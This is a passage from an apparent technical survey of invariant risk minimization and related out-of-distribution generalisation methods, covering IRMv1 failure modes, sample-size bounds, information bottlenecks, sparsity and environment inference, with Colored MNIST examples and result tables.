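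They also argue that if the training environments covered all possible environments, ERM or group DRO would do just as well as IRM. This does not hold if training covers the possible inputs but not the possible correlations. In Colored MNIST, both colours occur with every digit in training, and the test environment changes only how often they occur with each label. The test environment has no new inputs on which a predictor could revert, and IRMv1 was far more accurate there than ERM. The theorem's bound on the share outside the balls is also too weak to be useful when there are few unstable features.

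### Representations that identify the environment

A network can avoid the IRM penalty more simply by learning a representation that gives each environment its own set of feature values. The constraint requires the expected label to match only at feature values that occur in more than one environment, so this representation satisfies it trivially. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that such a representation is also accurate in training when the environment predicts the label.

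Suppose 90% of examples have label 1 in one environment and 10% do in the other. A network that recognises the environment can output log-odds of $+2.2$ for every example in the first and $-2.2$ for every example in the second. These are the correct log-odds, so rescaling them cannot reduce the risk in either environment, and the IRMv1 penalty is zero. The network is 90% accurate, compared with 75% for the digit rule in Colored MNIST, and it has a lower IRMv1 objective than that rule at every value of $\lambda$. Adding environments need not help, because the network can learn a separate output for each one.

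Guo and colleagues built a variant of Colored MNIST with these label frequencies and the usual 25% label noise. Colour partly indicates the environment. With probability $\rho$, images with label 1 are green in the first environment and blue in the second, while images with label 0 are red in both. At test time, both labels are equally common and red mostly indicates label 1. They selected models by loss on held-out training data. The table shows average test accuracy.

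| $\rho$ | ERM | IRMv1 | Feature matching alone | IRMv1 with feature matching | ERM on greyscale images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 30.2% | 58.0% | 30.4% | 70.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.85 | 27.8% | 50.6% | 29.5% | 63.9% | 73.5% |
| 0.90 | 24.6% | 49.3% | 25.5% | 49.3% | 73.6% |

IRMv1 was still at least 20 points above ERM but lost most of its advantage over guessing. The evidence that it avoided the penalty in the way described is indirect, because Guo and colleagues infer the cause from accuracies and do not report how far the representations of the two environments overlap. A rule that identifies the environment from colour and predicts its more common label would be right 35% of the time at test, so the networks must have used shape as well.

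This problem is hard to see in the original Colored MNIST because its two training environments are nearly alike. The labels are equally common in both, and colour predicts the label only slightly more reliably in one, so it is hard to tell from an image which environment it came from. When Guo and colleagues changed the training data step by step from the original version to theirs, IRMv1's accuracy fell gradually. Greater differences between environments rule out more unstable combinations in the linear theory, but they also make the environments easier for a network to recognise.

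Balancing the labels within each environment did not solve the problem, because a network can still combine colour with its estimate of the environment. Guo and colleagues had more success adding a penalty that pushes each class's features towards the same distribution in every environment, so that the representations overlap. In the version shown in the table, a second network is trained to identify the environment from the features and the label, while the first is trained to prevent this. Adding the penalty recovered most of the lost accuracy at $\rho=0.8$ but none at $\rho=0.9$. The penalty alone did about as badly as ERM throughout.

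## When the training environments differ only slightly

A network can easily recognise environments that differ a lot, but environments that differ only slightly give little evidence about which features are unstable. Even with unlimited data, a slight difference may not be enough to identify the stable predictor. When data is limited, the network also needs enough examples to tell that difference from sampling noise.

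### Two environments and unlimited data

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) studies the first question by reducing Colored MNIST to two inputs. The label $Y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input $X_1$ represents the digit's shape and differs from the label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment. The input $X_2$ represents colour and differs from the label with probability $\beta_e$, which varies between environments.

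Any two distinct environments provably have the same invariant predictors as the whole family, in which $\beta_e$ takes every value between 0 and 1. For IRMv1, this follows because the derivative that the penalty squares has the form $F+\beta_e G$, where $F$ and $G$ depend only on the predictor. If the derivative is zero at two values of $\beta_e$, then $F$ and $G$ are both zero, so it is zero at every value. Training environments with colour error rates of 14.9% and 15.1% therefore determine the same invariant predictors as environments with rates of 10% and 20%, and these predictors are also invariant in a test environment with a rate of 90%.

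### Where IRMv1 differs from ideal IRM

The theorem guarantees that predictors which satisfy the invariance condition in training also satisfy it at test, but too many predictors satisfy IRMv1's version of the condition. Under ideal IRM, only the rule that always predicts zero and the rule that uses shape alone satisfy it. IRMv1 requires only that rescaling the output would not reduce the risk, and some rules that use colour also meet this requirement.

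Suppose that $\alpha=0.1$ and that colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other, so shape is the more reliable feature in both. The table gives each predictor's weights and its loss, which is half the squared error.

| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Loss, colour errs 20% | Loss, colour errs 25% | Loss, colour errs 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
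| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but their predictor gives 0.30. IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and its weight on colour grows as $\lambda$ increases. The first three predictors all follow shape whenever shape and colour disagree, so each is 90% accurate in every environment. Their losses differ only because their confidence differs.

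The reason is an accidental cancellation. With $a=1-2\alpha$ and $b_e=1-2\beta_e$, the rule $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$ passes the rescaling check if

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e=w_1a+w_2b_e .$$

This holds in two environments only if the terms containing $b_e$ cancel, which requires $w_2=0$ or $w_1=1/(2a)$. The second case gives

$$w_2=\pm\sqrt{\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{4a^2}} .$$

The resulting rule is not invariant. When shape indicates 1 and colour indicates −1, the average label is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other, but the rule predicts 0.29 in both.

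These extra solutions exist only if predicting from shape is wrong less than about 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). Colored MNIST has 25% label noise, so the problem does not appear there. Adding environments does not help in the example, because IRMv1 yields the same rule for any number of them, as long as predicting from colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. Under the logistic loss, the same failure appears when predicting from shape is wrong less than about 7.7% of the time.

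Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on coloured digits with 100 random settings. With the original noise levels, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM. With the noise levels in the table, the two did about equally well, so training did not fully reproduce IRMv1's predicted disadvantage. The disadvantage was more visible in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

### An invariant predictor that generalises worse

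Ideal IRM can also select a poor predictor when several predictors are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct environments with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the expected label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone. Given both inputs, the expected label varies across environments, so an invariant predictor can use only one of them.

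The first input takes its three values equally often everywhere. The second is zero with probability $\tfrac13+2\theta_e$, where $\theta_e$ lies between $-\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac13$. The losses of the two predictors are

$$0.47\quad\text{for } 0.3X_1,\qquad 0.47+0.09\,\theta_e\quad\text{for } 0.3X_2 .$$

If $\theta_e$ is negative in all training environments, IRM selects $X_2$. But as $\theta_e$ approaches $\tfrac13$, $X_2$ is almost always zero, and the loss rises to 0.50, the same as for the rule that always predicts zero. The relation between $X_2$ and the label never changes, but $X_2$ varies less and so carries less information.

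Koyama and Yamaguchi's rule of choosing the most informative stable feature does not cover this case, because it requires all stable features to be functions of a single one. Requiring the joint distribution of feature and label to stay the same would rule out $X_2$, but it would also rule out every useful feature when the label frequencies change.

### When a small range determines a wide one

An invariance found in a small range of environments may fail outside that range, even if the environments change continuously. Kamath and colleagues show this with a path through the two-input environments. Along the first quarter of the path, predictions from shape are wrong 10% of the time, while the error rate for colour rises from 0 to 30%. After that, colour's error rate stays at 30% and shape's starts to rise. Shape would therefore appear stable even with infinitely many training environments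 from the first quarter.

The path has a corner, which a stronger smoothness condition rules out. Suppose that each probability is an analytic function of the environment's parameters, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. The values of such a function on any small interval determine it everywhere else. Kamath and colleagues prove that, under this condition and with finitely many inputs and labels, two training environments picked at random will, with probability one, give ideal IRM the same invariant predictors as the whole family.

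The proof considers each group of inputs that a representation might merge into one feature value. If a group's expected label varies at all across the family, it has zero probability of being the same in two randomly chosen environments. Because there are only finitely many groups, two random environments are enough, with probability one, to detect every group whose expected label varies. Linear models of continuous inputs need more environments because they allow infinitely many combinations. For IRMv1, and for infinite input spaces, Kamath and colleagues' general theorem requires a continuum of training environments.

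The smoothness condition is an assumption about the future that training data cannot confirm. A hospital can check that its patient mix has varied smoothly so far, but not that a new scanner won't change how its data shift. The theorem also requires exact equality, so a group whose expected label changes by one part in a million counts as unstable, even though no realistic dataset would show the change.

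### Sampling noise in extrapolated risks

The cost of a slight difference is easiest to see in risk extrapolation. In Colored MNIST, the weights 8 and −7 that turn the colour rule's training errors of 20% and 10% into its test error of 90% also multiply the sampling noise. With $n$ examples per environment, the estimated error has the standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{8^2\times0.2\times0.8+7^2\times0.1\times0.9}{n}},$$

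which is 0.04 for $n=10{,}000$. If colour instead errs 14% and 16% of the time, the average is still 15%, but reaching 90% requires weights of 38 and −37, and the standard error rises to 0.19.

| Colour error in training | Examples per environment | Standard error of extrapolated error | Difference between training errors, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 10,000 | 0.04 | 20 |
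| 10% and 20% | 1,000 | 0.12 | 6.3 |
| 14% and 16% | 10,000 | 0.19 | 4.0 |
| 14% and 16% | 1,000 | 0.60 | 1.3 |

In the last row, the colour rule's sample errors put the two environments in the wrong order about one time in ten. The digit rule looks no more stable than the colour rule, because its sample errors typically differ by about two percentage points even though its true error is 25% in both environments. The colour rule's true errors differ by about the same amount.

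If the environments differ by one fifth as much, the same precision requires about 25 times as many examples. At 14% and 16%, each environment would need about 245,000 examples to match the first row of the table.

Exact invariance constraints are even more fragile. Kamath and colleagues took three two-input environments in which predictions from shape are wrong 25% of the time and predictions from colour are wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. They then changed these rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling noise. This was enough to make the constraint select the rule that always predicts zero instead of the shape rule. IRMv1 behaves almost the same on both sets of rates when $\lambda$ is moderate, but as $\lambda$ grows, it abruptly switches to predicting zero on the altered rates. $\lambda$ should therefore increase only as the amount of data does.

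### How much data IRM needs compared with ERM

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, derive sample sizes that guarantee success for each method. Under covariate shift, both methods learn the same predictor. For a finite set $\mathcal H$ of candidate predictors that includes the right one, ERM comes within $\nu$ of the lowest risk with probability at least $1-\delta$ given

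$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$$

examples, where $L$ bounds the loss. For a large enough $\mathcal H$, IRM's formula has a 4 in place of the 2, which makes little difference.

When the inputs include effects of the label, or share hidden causes with it, ERM stays biased even with unlimited data. For linear models, IRM comes within $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the right weights using a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. Halving the distance therefore takes 16 times as many examples. The result extends to polynomial models, but with $n$ inputs and a polynomial of degree $p$, the number of environments has to grow like $n^p$.

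The theorem assumes that the environments differ substantially. At every clearly wrong set of weights, the gradients of the risk in the different environments must point in sufficiently different directions. When the environments are nearly identical, these gradients are almost parallel, so the condition fails and the theorem guarantees nothing.

A more general result by Ahuja and colleagues does not need this condition, but it guarantees only that the solution nearly solves the IRM problem. The number of examples it requires grows as $1/\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest gap between any candidate's penalty and the threshold for accepting it. With unlimited data, the best colour rule's IRMv1 penalty is 0.015 when the errors are 10% and 20%, and 0.0006 when they are 14% and 16%. A threshold that separates the colour rule from the digit rule leaves a gap 25 times smaller in the second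 case, so the bound on the number of examples is 625 times larger. This is much more than the factor of 25 in the direct calculation because the theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, not the smallest possible number.

In tests on four versions of Colored MNIST with 1,000 to 60,000 training images, IRM and ERM performed similarly under covariate shift. In the other three versions, IRM had a lower test error, and ERM did poorly at every sample size. When a hidden cause linked colour to the label, however, IRM's error was 45%, only slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, while ERM's was about 70%. All four versions used colour parameters of 10% and 20% in the training environments, so the experiment did not test smaller differences between environments.

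### Stronger penalties for smaller differences

Training environments that differ only slightly require a much stronger penalty, even with unlimited data. If the colour rule is wrong 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other, the digit rule has a lower V-REx objective than the colour rule only when $\beta$ exceeds 80. With error rates of 14% and 16%, $\beta$ must exceed 2,000. For IRMv1, the corresponding threshold for $\lambda$ rises from about 19 to about 460.

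Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, derive a general formula using the physics of phase transitions. A magnet loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature, and in a simple two-layer linear model, some penalties remove an unstable feature entirely at a critical strength:

$$\lambda_c=\frac{a^2/\mu-\mu}{\gamma}.$$

Here $a$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the label in training, $\mu$ is the strength of ordinary weight decay, and $\gamma$ measures how much the feature varies between environments. For penalties that match average feature values, $\gamma$ is proportional to the squared differences between those averages. With $a=0.7$, $\mu=0.2$ and $\gamma=1$, the critical strength is 2.25. If the environments differ one fifth as much, $\gamma$ falls to 0.04 and the critical strength rises to about 56.

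Penalties that match average feature values can reduce a feature's weight to exactly zero at a finite penalty strength, but V-REx and IRMv1 usually cannot. These two penalties shrink the weight only gradually as it approaches zero, so some of it remains at any finite strength.

A strong penalty also acts on sampling noise in the stable features. Wang and colleagues measured this for a method that matches feature averages, using four training environments. The stable feature had the same true average in each, but its sample averages differed slightly by chance. At a penalty strength of 100, these differences pushed the stable feature's weight towards zero with a force of 2.86 when each environment had 256 examples, and 0.05 when it had 8,192. Weight decay contributed 0.2. Training damaged the stable feature at lower penalty strengths with the smaller samples than with the larger ones.

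A similar problem occurred with images. In one experiment, some MNIST digits had a bright marker in the corner. The marker's correlation with the label ranged only from 0.66 to 0.74 across four training environments, then reversed to −0.70 at test. The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. With 25% label noise, a model that uses only the digit can reach an AUC of about 0.75.

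| Images in the training environments | ERM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Same 43,370 digits in each | 0.215 | 0.735 |
| Different 10,840 digits in each | 0.217 | 0.545 |

When every environment contained the same digits with the same labels, only the marker could make the risks differ, and V-REx nearly reached the limit. When the environments contained different digits, carefully matched in appearance, it barely beat chance. Its response to the marker was only 9% of ERM's, but its scores for different digits had also moved closer together, so even this small response changed their ranking. The second setup had fewer examples per environment as well as different digits, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these two differences. The second row is closer to practice because real environments rarely contain identical examples.

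### Models that fit their training data perfectly

Once a network has memorised its training examples, the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties are close to zero. Under squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero for a perfect fit because rescaling the output cannot reduce the risk.

A linear example shows which features the model then relies on. Suppose that each training image has, besides shape and colour, one detail of size $s$ that no other image shares. The model can fit each label exactly by putting a suitable weight on that image's detail, whatever weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ it gives to shape and colour. Under ERM, V-REx or IRMv1, each step of gradient descent adds some combination of the training inputs to the weights. If training starts from zero, only one perfect fit is reachable, and its weights on shape and colour minimise

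$$\sum_i\big(y_i-w_1x_{i1}-w_2x_{i2}\big)^2+s^2\,(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

This is least squares on the pooled data with a little regularisation. So if training reaches a perfect fit, all three methods give the same predictor, however strong the invariance penalty. New images do not share the memorised details, so the predictor relies on colour as much as one from ordinary regularised training would.

Because nonlinear networks have many reachable solutions, the result does not apply to them exactly. It still supports Krueger and colleagues' advice to strengthen the penalty as soon as overfitting begins.

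### Whether a larger training shift helps

Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that larger differences between training environments bring even ERM closer to the invariant predictor. They trained several methods on two versions of Colored MNIST and tested them on data where colour indicates the wrong label 90% of the time. The table shows test accuracy.

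| Method | Colour errs 10% and 20% in training | Colour errs 10% and 50% in training |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| V-REx | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 64.5% | 64.5% |

In another experiment, the gap between the training environments widened in ten steps while colour's error in the first environment stayed at 10%. ERM's test accuracy rose from 28% to 56%, and its accuracy in the first environment fell from 84% to 73%.

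Widening the gap between environments also makes colour less reliable on average. In the table, colour's average error rises from 15% to 30%, which is more than the digit rule's 25%. With unlimited data, ERM would therefore learn the digit rule in the second version. ERM uses only the pooled data, so colour errors of 29% and 31% would affect it the same way as 10% and 50%. The gap itself may well help IRM, but the experiment does not show by how much.

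Zheng and Teng's regression experiment has the same problem. It compares two datasets in which an effect of the label carries noise. The noise variance ranges from 1 to 3 across three environments in the first dataset, and from 1 to 30 across thirty environments in the second. The average variance rises from 2 to 15.5, which by itself reduces the least-squares weight on the effect from about 0.33 to 0.06.

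Their theorem does not show that larger differences between environments help either. It bounds the share of environments in which a learned predictor is far from the right one, and the bound improves as a constant $\alpha$ grows. But $\alpha$ is only an upper limit on the differences between environments, so identical environments satisfy the assumption for every permitted value of $\alpha$.

Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, considers ordinary training with a penalty on model complexity. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average test risk exceeds the measured training risk by at most

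$$\Big(\frac{2\sigma^2\kappa^2}{\lambda EN}+\beta^*\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2EN}}+C\rho$$

for $E$ environments with $N$ examples each and a complexity penalty of strength $\lambda$. The constants $\sigma$ and $\kappa$ limit how sharply the loss and the predictions can vary, and $\beta^*$ is the smallest change in measured risk that any candidate model shows when one training environment is replaced. More data or a stronger penalty reduces the first term, so the bound supports strong regularisation when examples are scarce.

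The last term, $C\rho$, is proportional to the average distance between the training and test distributions, and neither more data nor regularisation reduces it. In the original Colored MNIST, with the error rate as the loss, the term is about 1.6. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound allows any test error. Zheng reports no experiments. The guarantee is useful only when the test shift is small, because it assumes no stable relation that would keep a predictor accurate under a large one.

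## Extra assumptions that can stand in for missing environments

When the training environments are too few or too similar to expose every unstable feature, a method needs extra assumptions to choose between predictors that fit the data equally well. Iterative feature matching and similar methods need fewer environments because they assume more about how the unstable features vary. Other assumptions reduce this requirement further, and some allow learning from a single environment or without environment labels.

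### Compression

In linear regression, a few training points can determine the weights, and therefore the prediction at every input. Class labels constrain the weights much less. Suppose there are two stable features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the training data contain only the points $(2,1)$, $(2,-1)$, $(-2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$. If the label is the number $z_1$, only the weights $(1,0)$ fit. If the label records only whether $z_1$ is positive, the rules "$z_1$ is positive" and "$z_1+z_2$ is positive" both fit all four points, but they disagree at $(1,-3)$.

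Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) prove in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that this problem is general. In their setting, the label depends on which side of a linear boundary the stable features lie on, and is randomly flipped at a fixed rate. If the stable features are bounded in training and leave a gap around the boundary, every deterministic algorithm does worse than the true rule in some possible environment, an obstacle that does not arise in linear regression.

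A guarantee for classification therefore needs a limit on the shift. Ahuja and colleagues assume overlap, meaning that every value the stable features take at test also occurs in some training environment, though perhaps much less often. Deng and Jia (2022) give a weaker condition in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. It requires only that every linear rule that is optimal for the stable features in training is also optimal at test. Doubling the coordinates of all four points would violate overlap but satisfy this condition, because any line that correctly separates the original points also separates the doubled ones.

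Even with overlap, invariance can fail to remove unstable features. In Colored MNIST, colour carries information about the noisy label that shape lacks. When people label photographs, the animal's shape usually settles the label and the background adds nothing. Ahuja and colleagues call such stable features fully informative, and their example has one stable feature, equal to the label (0 or 1), and one unstable feature that agrees with it with probability $p_e$. Take the rule that predicts 1 if

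$$x_{\text{stable}}+0.5\,x_{\text{unstable}}>0.75 .$$

The rule is always right in training, whatever $p_e$ is. No classifier can improve on zero error, so the rule satisfies the IRM constraint for error rates in any number of environments. But if the unstable feature moves to $-5$ for label 1 and to $5$ for label 0, the rule is always wrong.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM and IRM both succeed if every combination of values of the stable and unstable features at test time also occurred in training. Both methods fail if the unstable features can take new values.

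Their remedy is an information bottleneck, which keeps as little information about the input as accurate prediction allows. They measure this information by entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the representation. With $p_e=0.9$, recording both features takes 1.47 bits and recording either one alone takes 1 bit. Only the stable feature gives zero error on its own.

The combined method, IB-IRM, chooses the predictor with the lowest entropy among those that satisfy the IRM constraint and have a low enough training risk. Entropy is hard to minimise directly, so the practical version penalises the variance of the output, which limits how large its entropy can be:

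$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\Big(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2+\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)\Big).$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives IB-ERM, which doesn't use environment labels. For linear classification with fully informative stable features, both versions provably reach the lowest possible out-of-distribution risk. The theorem assumes overlap, a gap at the boundary, and unstable features that are linear functions of the stable ones plus bounded noise. It doesn't require a minimum number of environments.

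Compression alone fails when the stable features are only partly informative. Suppose two stable bits determine the label except for some noise, and one unstable bit copies the label with fewer errors. The unstable bit is shorter than the stable pair and predicts the label more accurately, so only invariance can exclude it. For linear regression with partly informative stable features, the guarantee for IB-IRM requires more than twice as many environments as inputs, so adding compression does not reduce the number of environments needed.

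The table shows test accuracy. In the modified Colored MNIST, shape fully determines the label.

| Dataset | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Colored MNIST | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Original Colored MNIST | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Camera-trap photographs | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO photographs | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when the user does not know whether the stable features are fully informative, because it has a guarantee either way. On the photographs, however, IB-IRM did worse than compression alone (IB-ERM). In a simulated version of the cow and camel task, IB-IRM's error was 0% with three environments but 43% with six, while IB-ERM's was 2% with six. Nothing in the theory explains why extra environments would hurt, so the cause is probably in the training or tuning.

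The assumption behind compression is false when the unstable feature is simpler than the stable one. In an example by Deng and Jia, the stable feature takes six equally likely values, and its sign gives the label. The unstable feature's sign also matches the label, but this feature takes only two values in each environment, $\pm1$ in one and $\pm0.5$ in the other. The stable feature takes 2.58 bits to record and the unstable one takes 1, so IB-IRM selects the unstable feature. The error is 100% when that feature's sign reverses at test.

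Deng and Jia propose adding counterfactual supervision, information about what the label would be if part of the representation were different. With it, their method provably recovers the stable features of a linear classification problem even from a single environment. This information is hard to obtain, however, because ordinary datasets record only what was observed.

### Sparsity

Limiting the number of features a rule may use can also give a guarantee from a single training environment. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel is always red. One rule that fits the data depends only on the animal. A second rule gives the same answer as the first when the pixel is red and the opposite answer otherwise. If the pixel is yellow at test time, the second rule gets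 every photograph wrong. It uses one more feature than the first, so a preference for sparse rules excludes it.

A rule is $k$-sparse if it depends on at most $k$ of the $n$ features. Suppose that the true rule $f$ is $k$-sparse and there is no label noise. The number of training examples required is of the order of

$$\frac{d+k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the permitted rules on $k$ features, a standard measure of how flexible they are. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $k$-sparse rule $h$ that fits all the training examples then has an error of at most $\epsilon$ on the training distribution and on every test distribution in which the features used by $h$ or $f$ have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features may change without limit.

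The proof uses the fact that whether $h$ and $f$ disagree on an example depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If the joint distribution of those features is unchanged, so is the probability of disagreement. The term $k\log n$ appears because the learner doesn't know which features matter. It grows slowly, only doubling when the number of features goes from a thousand to a million.

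The match has to include the features used by both the learned rule and the true rule. If the user permits two features in the pixel example, the harmful rule fits the training data again. The guarantee does not cover that rule, because it uses the pixel, whose distribution has changed.

Aaronson and colleagues relax the exact match by requiring only that any event with probability at least $\epsilon$ at test was at least $r$ times as likely in training as at test. The required number of examples then grows roughly as $1/r$. If a combination of relevant features makes up 1% of the training data and 50% of the test data, $r$ is at most 0.02, and the bound requires at least 50 times as many examples.

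Sparsity does not help if an unstable feature alone predicts the training labels perfectly. If every training cow stands on grass and no camel does, a rule that uses only grass is as sparse as one that uses only shape. A learner that picks grass has no guarantee of accuracy once cows appear on beaches, because the joint distribution of grass and shape has changed.

With label noise, the guarantee weakens to

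$$\text{test error}\le\frac{\mathrm{opt}+\lambda}{r}+\epsilon ,$$

where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest training error of any permitted rule and $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of training and test error that a single rule achieves. For Colored MNIST, treat shape and colour as the two features and allow one of them. The colour rule gives $\mathrm{opt}=0.15$, the digit rule gives $\lambda=0.5$, and $r$ is 0.46. The bound is about 1.4, so it permits any error at all, and the learner does choose colour.

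The result also depends on how one represents the data, since a rule that depends on a single concept may depend on hundreds of pixels when the inputs are images. Aaronson and colleagues extend the result to rules that depend on a few linear combinations of the inputs. In general, the number of examples then has to grow in proportion to $n$ instead of $\log n$.

They illustrated the idea with US census data, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained logistic regressions, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, on 81,451 people in California and tested them on 58,797 people in Texas. Accuracy here is the average over the two classes.

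| Features used | Accuracy, held-out Californians | Accuracy, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The densest model scored more than nine points lower than the best one in Texas, although the two were equally good in California. Choosing the model by validation accuracy in California, which requires no Texan data, selects one with 449 features and avoids most of this gap. Models with more features also used features whose individual distributions differed more between the states. Aaronson and colleagues point out that this association does not verify their condition, which concerns the joint distribution of a set of features that includes the unknown ones in the true rule.

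### Inferring environments from side information

Sometimes the data come from several environments, but nobody recorded which environment each example came from. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the pooled inputs and labels are then not enough to identify the stable features. It describes two ways to generate the same data from two binary features.

- $X_1$ matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, and $X_2$ matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
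- $X_2$ matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, and $X_1$ matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

In both cases, the two features are independent given the label, so the pooled data have the same joint distribution, in which $X_1$ matches the label 75% of the time and $X_2$ matches it 85% of the time. But the stable feature is $X_1$ in one case and $X_2$ in the other. Lin and colleagues prove that such an alternative exists for any pooled distribution in which unstable features are related to the label.

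Any method that works without environment labels must therefore make an extra assumption. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) assumes that ordinary training relies on the unstable feature. Its method, EIIL, has three steps.

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed and divide the examples into two environments so that its IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
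3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM or group DRO.

If the reference model uses only colour, EIIL's most revealing split puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then disagrees with the label 0% and 100% of the time, the largest possible difference, instead of 10% and 20% as in the original environments, while shape remains equally reliable in both new ones. EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM on the original environments. On the waterbird images, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while group DRO with the true group labels reached 84.6%.

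The same procedure does harm when the reference model relies on the stable feature. Creager and colleagues found that EIIL failed on Colored MNIST when label noise was below 10%, because the reference model, trained with ERM, then relied on shape, and the inferred environments made shape look unstable. EIIL did well at every noise level when they built the reference model to use only colour.

Lin and colleagues tested this weakness on a variant of Colored MNIST in which colour is stable and shape is not, as in their second case. The table shows test accuracy.

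| Method | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with true environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only the method with environment labels does well in both.

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, infers environments from an auxiliary variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. A function $\rho(Z)$ assigns the example to one of $K$ environments, possibly in fractions. Training solves

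$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_{\rho_k}(w\circ\Phi)-R_{\rho_k}(w_k\circ\Phi)\big].$$

The bracket measures how much a classifier fitted to inferred environment $k$ would improve on the shared one. The function $\rho$ is chosen to divide the data into environments that make these improvements as large as possible, while $\Phi$ is chosen to produce features that leave nothing to improve. Wang and colleagues later combined this objective with their adjustable penalty weight.

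Lin and colleagues prove that when ZIN is used to select features, it finds exactly the stable ones under two necessary conditions and some technical assumptions. The auxiliary variable $Z$ must add no information about the label once the stable features are known, and for every unstable feature, some way of dividing the data based on $Z$ must expose its instability.

An auxiliary variable must add no information, so it cannot be a direct cause or effect of the label. Dividing the data by the label itself shows why. One environment would contain only label 1 and the other only label 0, so even the stable features would appear unstable. EIIL assigns each example separately and can use its label, so nothing prevents it from dividing the data this way.

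An auxiliary variable such as time can replace missing environment labels, but it can't make up for environments that differ too little. In one simulation, the stable feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the unstable feature matched it 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. With time as the auxiliary variable, ZIN's worst test accuracy was 85.4%, almost the same as IRM's 85.5% with the true environments. ERM scored 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%. When the unstable feature matched the label 90% of the time in the second half, which made the halves more alike, ZIN fell to 75.9% and IRM to 76.5%.

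The results on real data depended on the choice of variable.

- **House prices.** Lin and colleagues trained on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and tested on houses built in the following 50 years. With the year of construction as the auxiliary variable, ZIN's mean squared error was 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ERM and 0.45 for IRM on environments of ten years each.
- **Smiling faces.** Gender correlated with smiling in the training photographs. ZIN had no access to gender, only to other annotations such as age and glasses. Worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, no better than ERM, and 67.3% with seven.
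- **Land cover.** The test data came from Africa and the training data from elsewhere. ERM scored 58.3%, ZIN 62.5% with climate variables and 66.1% with location. Lin and colleagues explain the difference by noting that climate carries information about land cover itself, which violates their condition.

Inferred environments also have uses other than invariance. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender that estimates which hidden environments are likely and averages its predictions over them. This method, too, needs structure beyond the observed data to identify those environments.

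### Geometry of the representation

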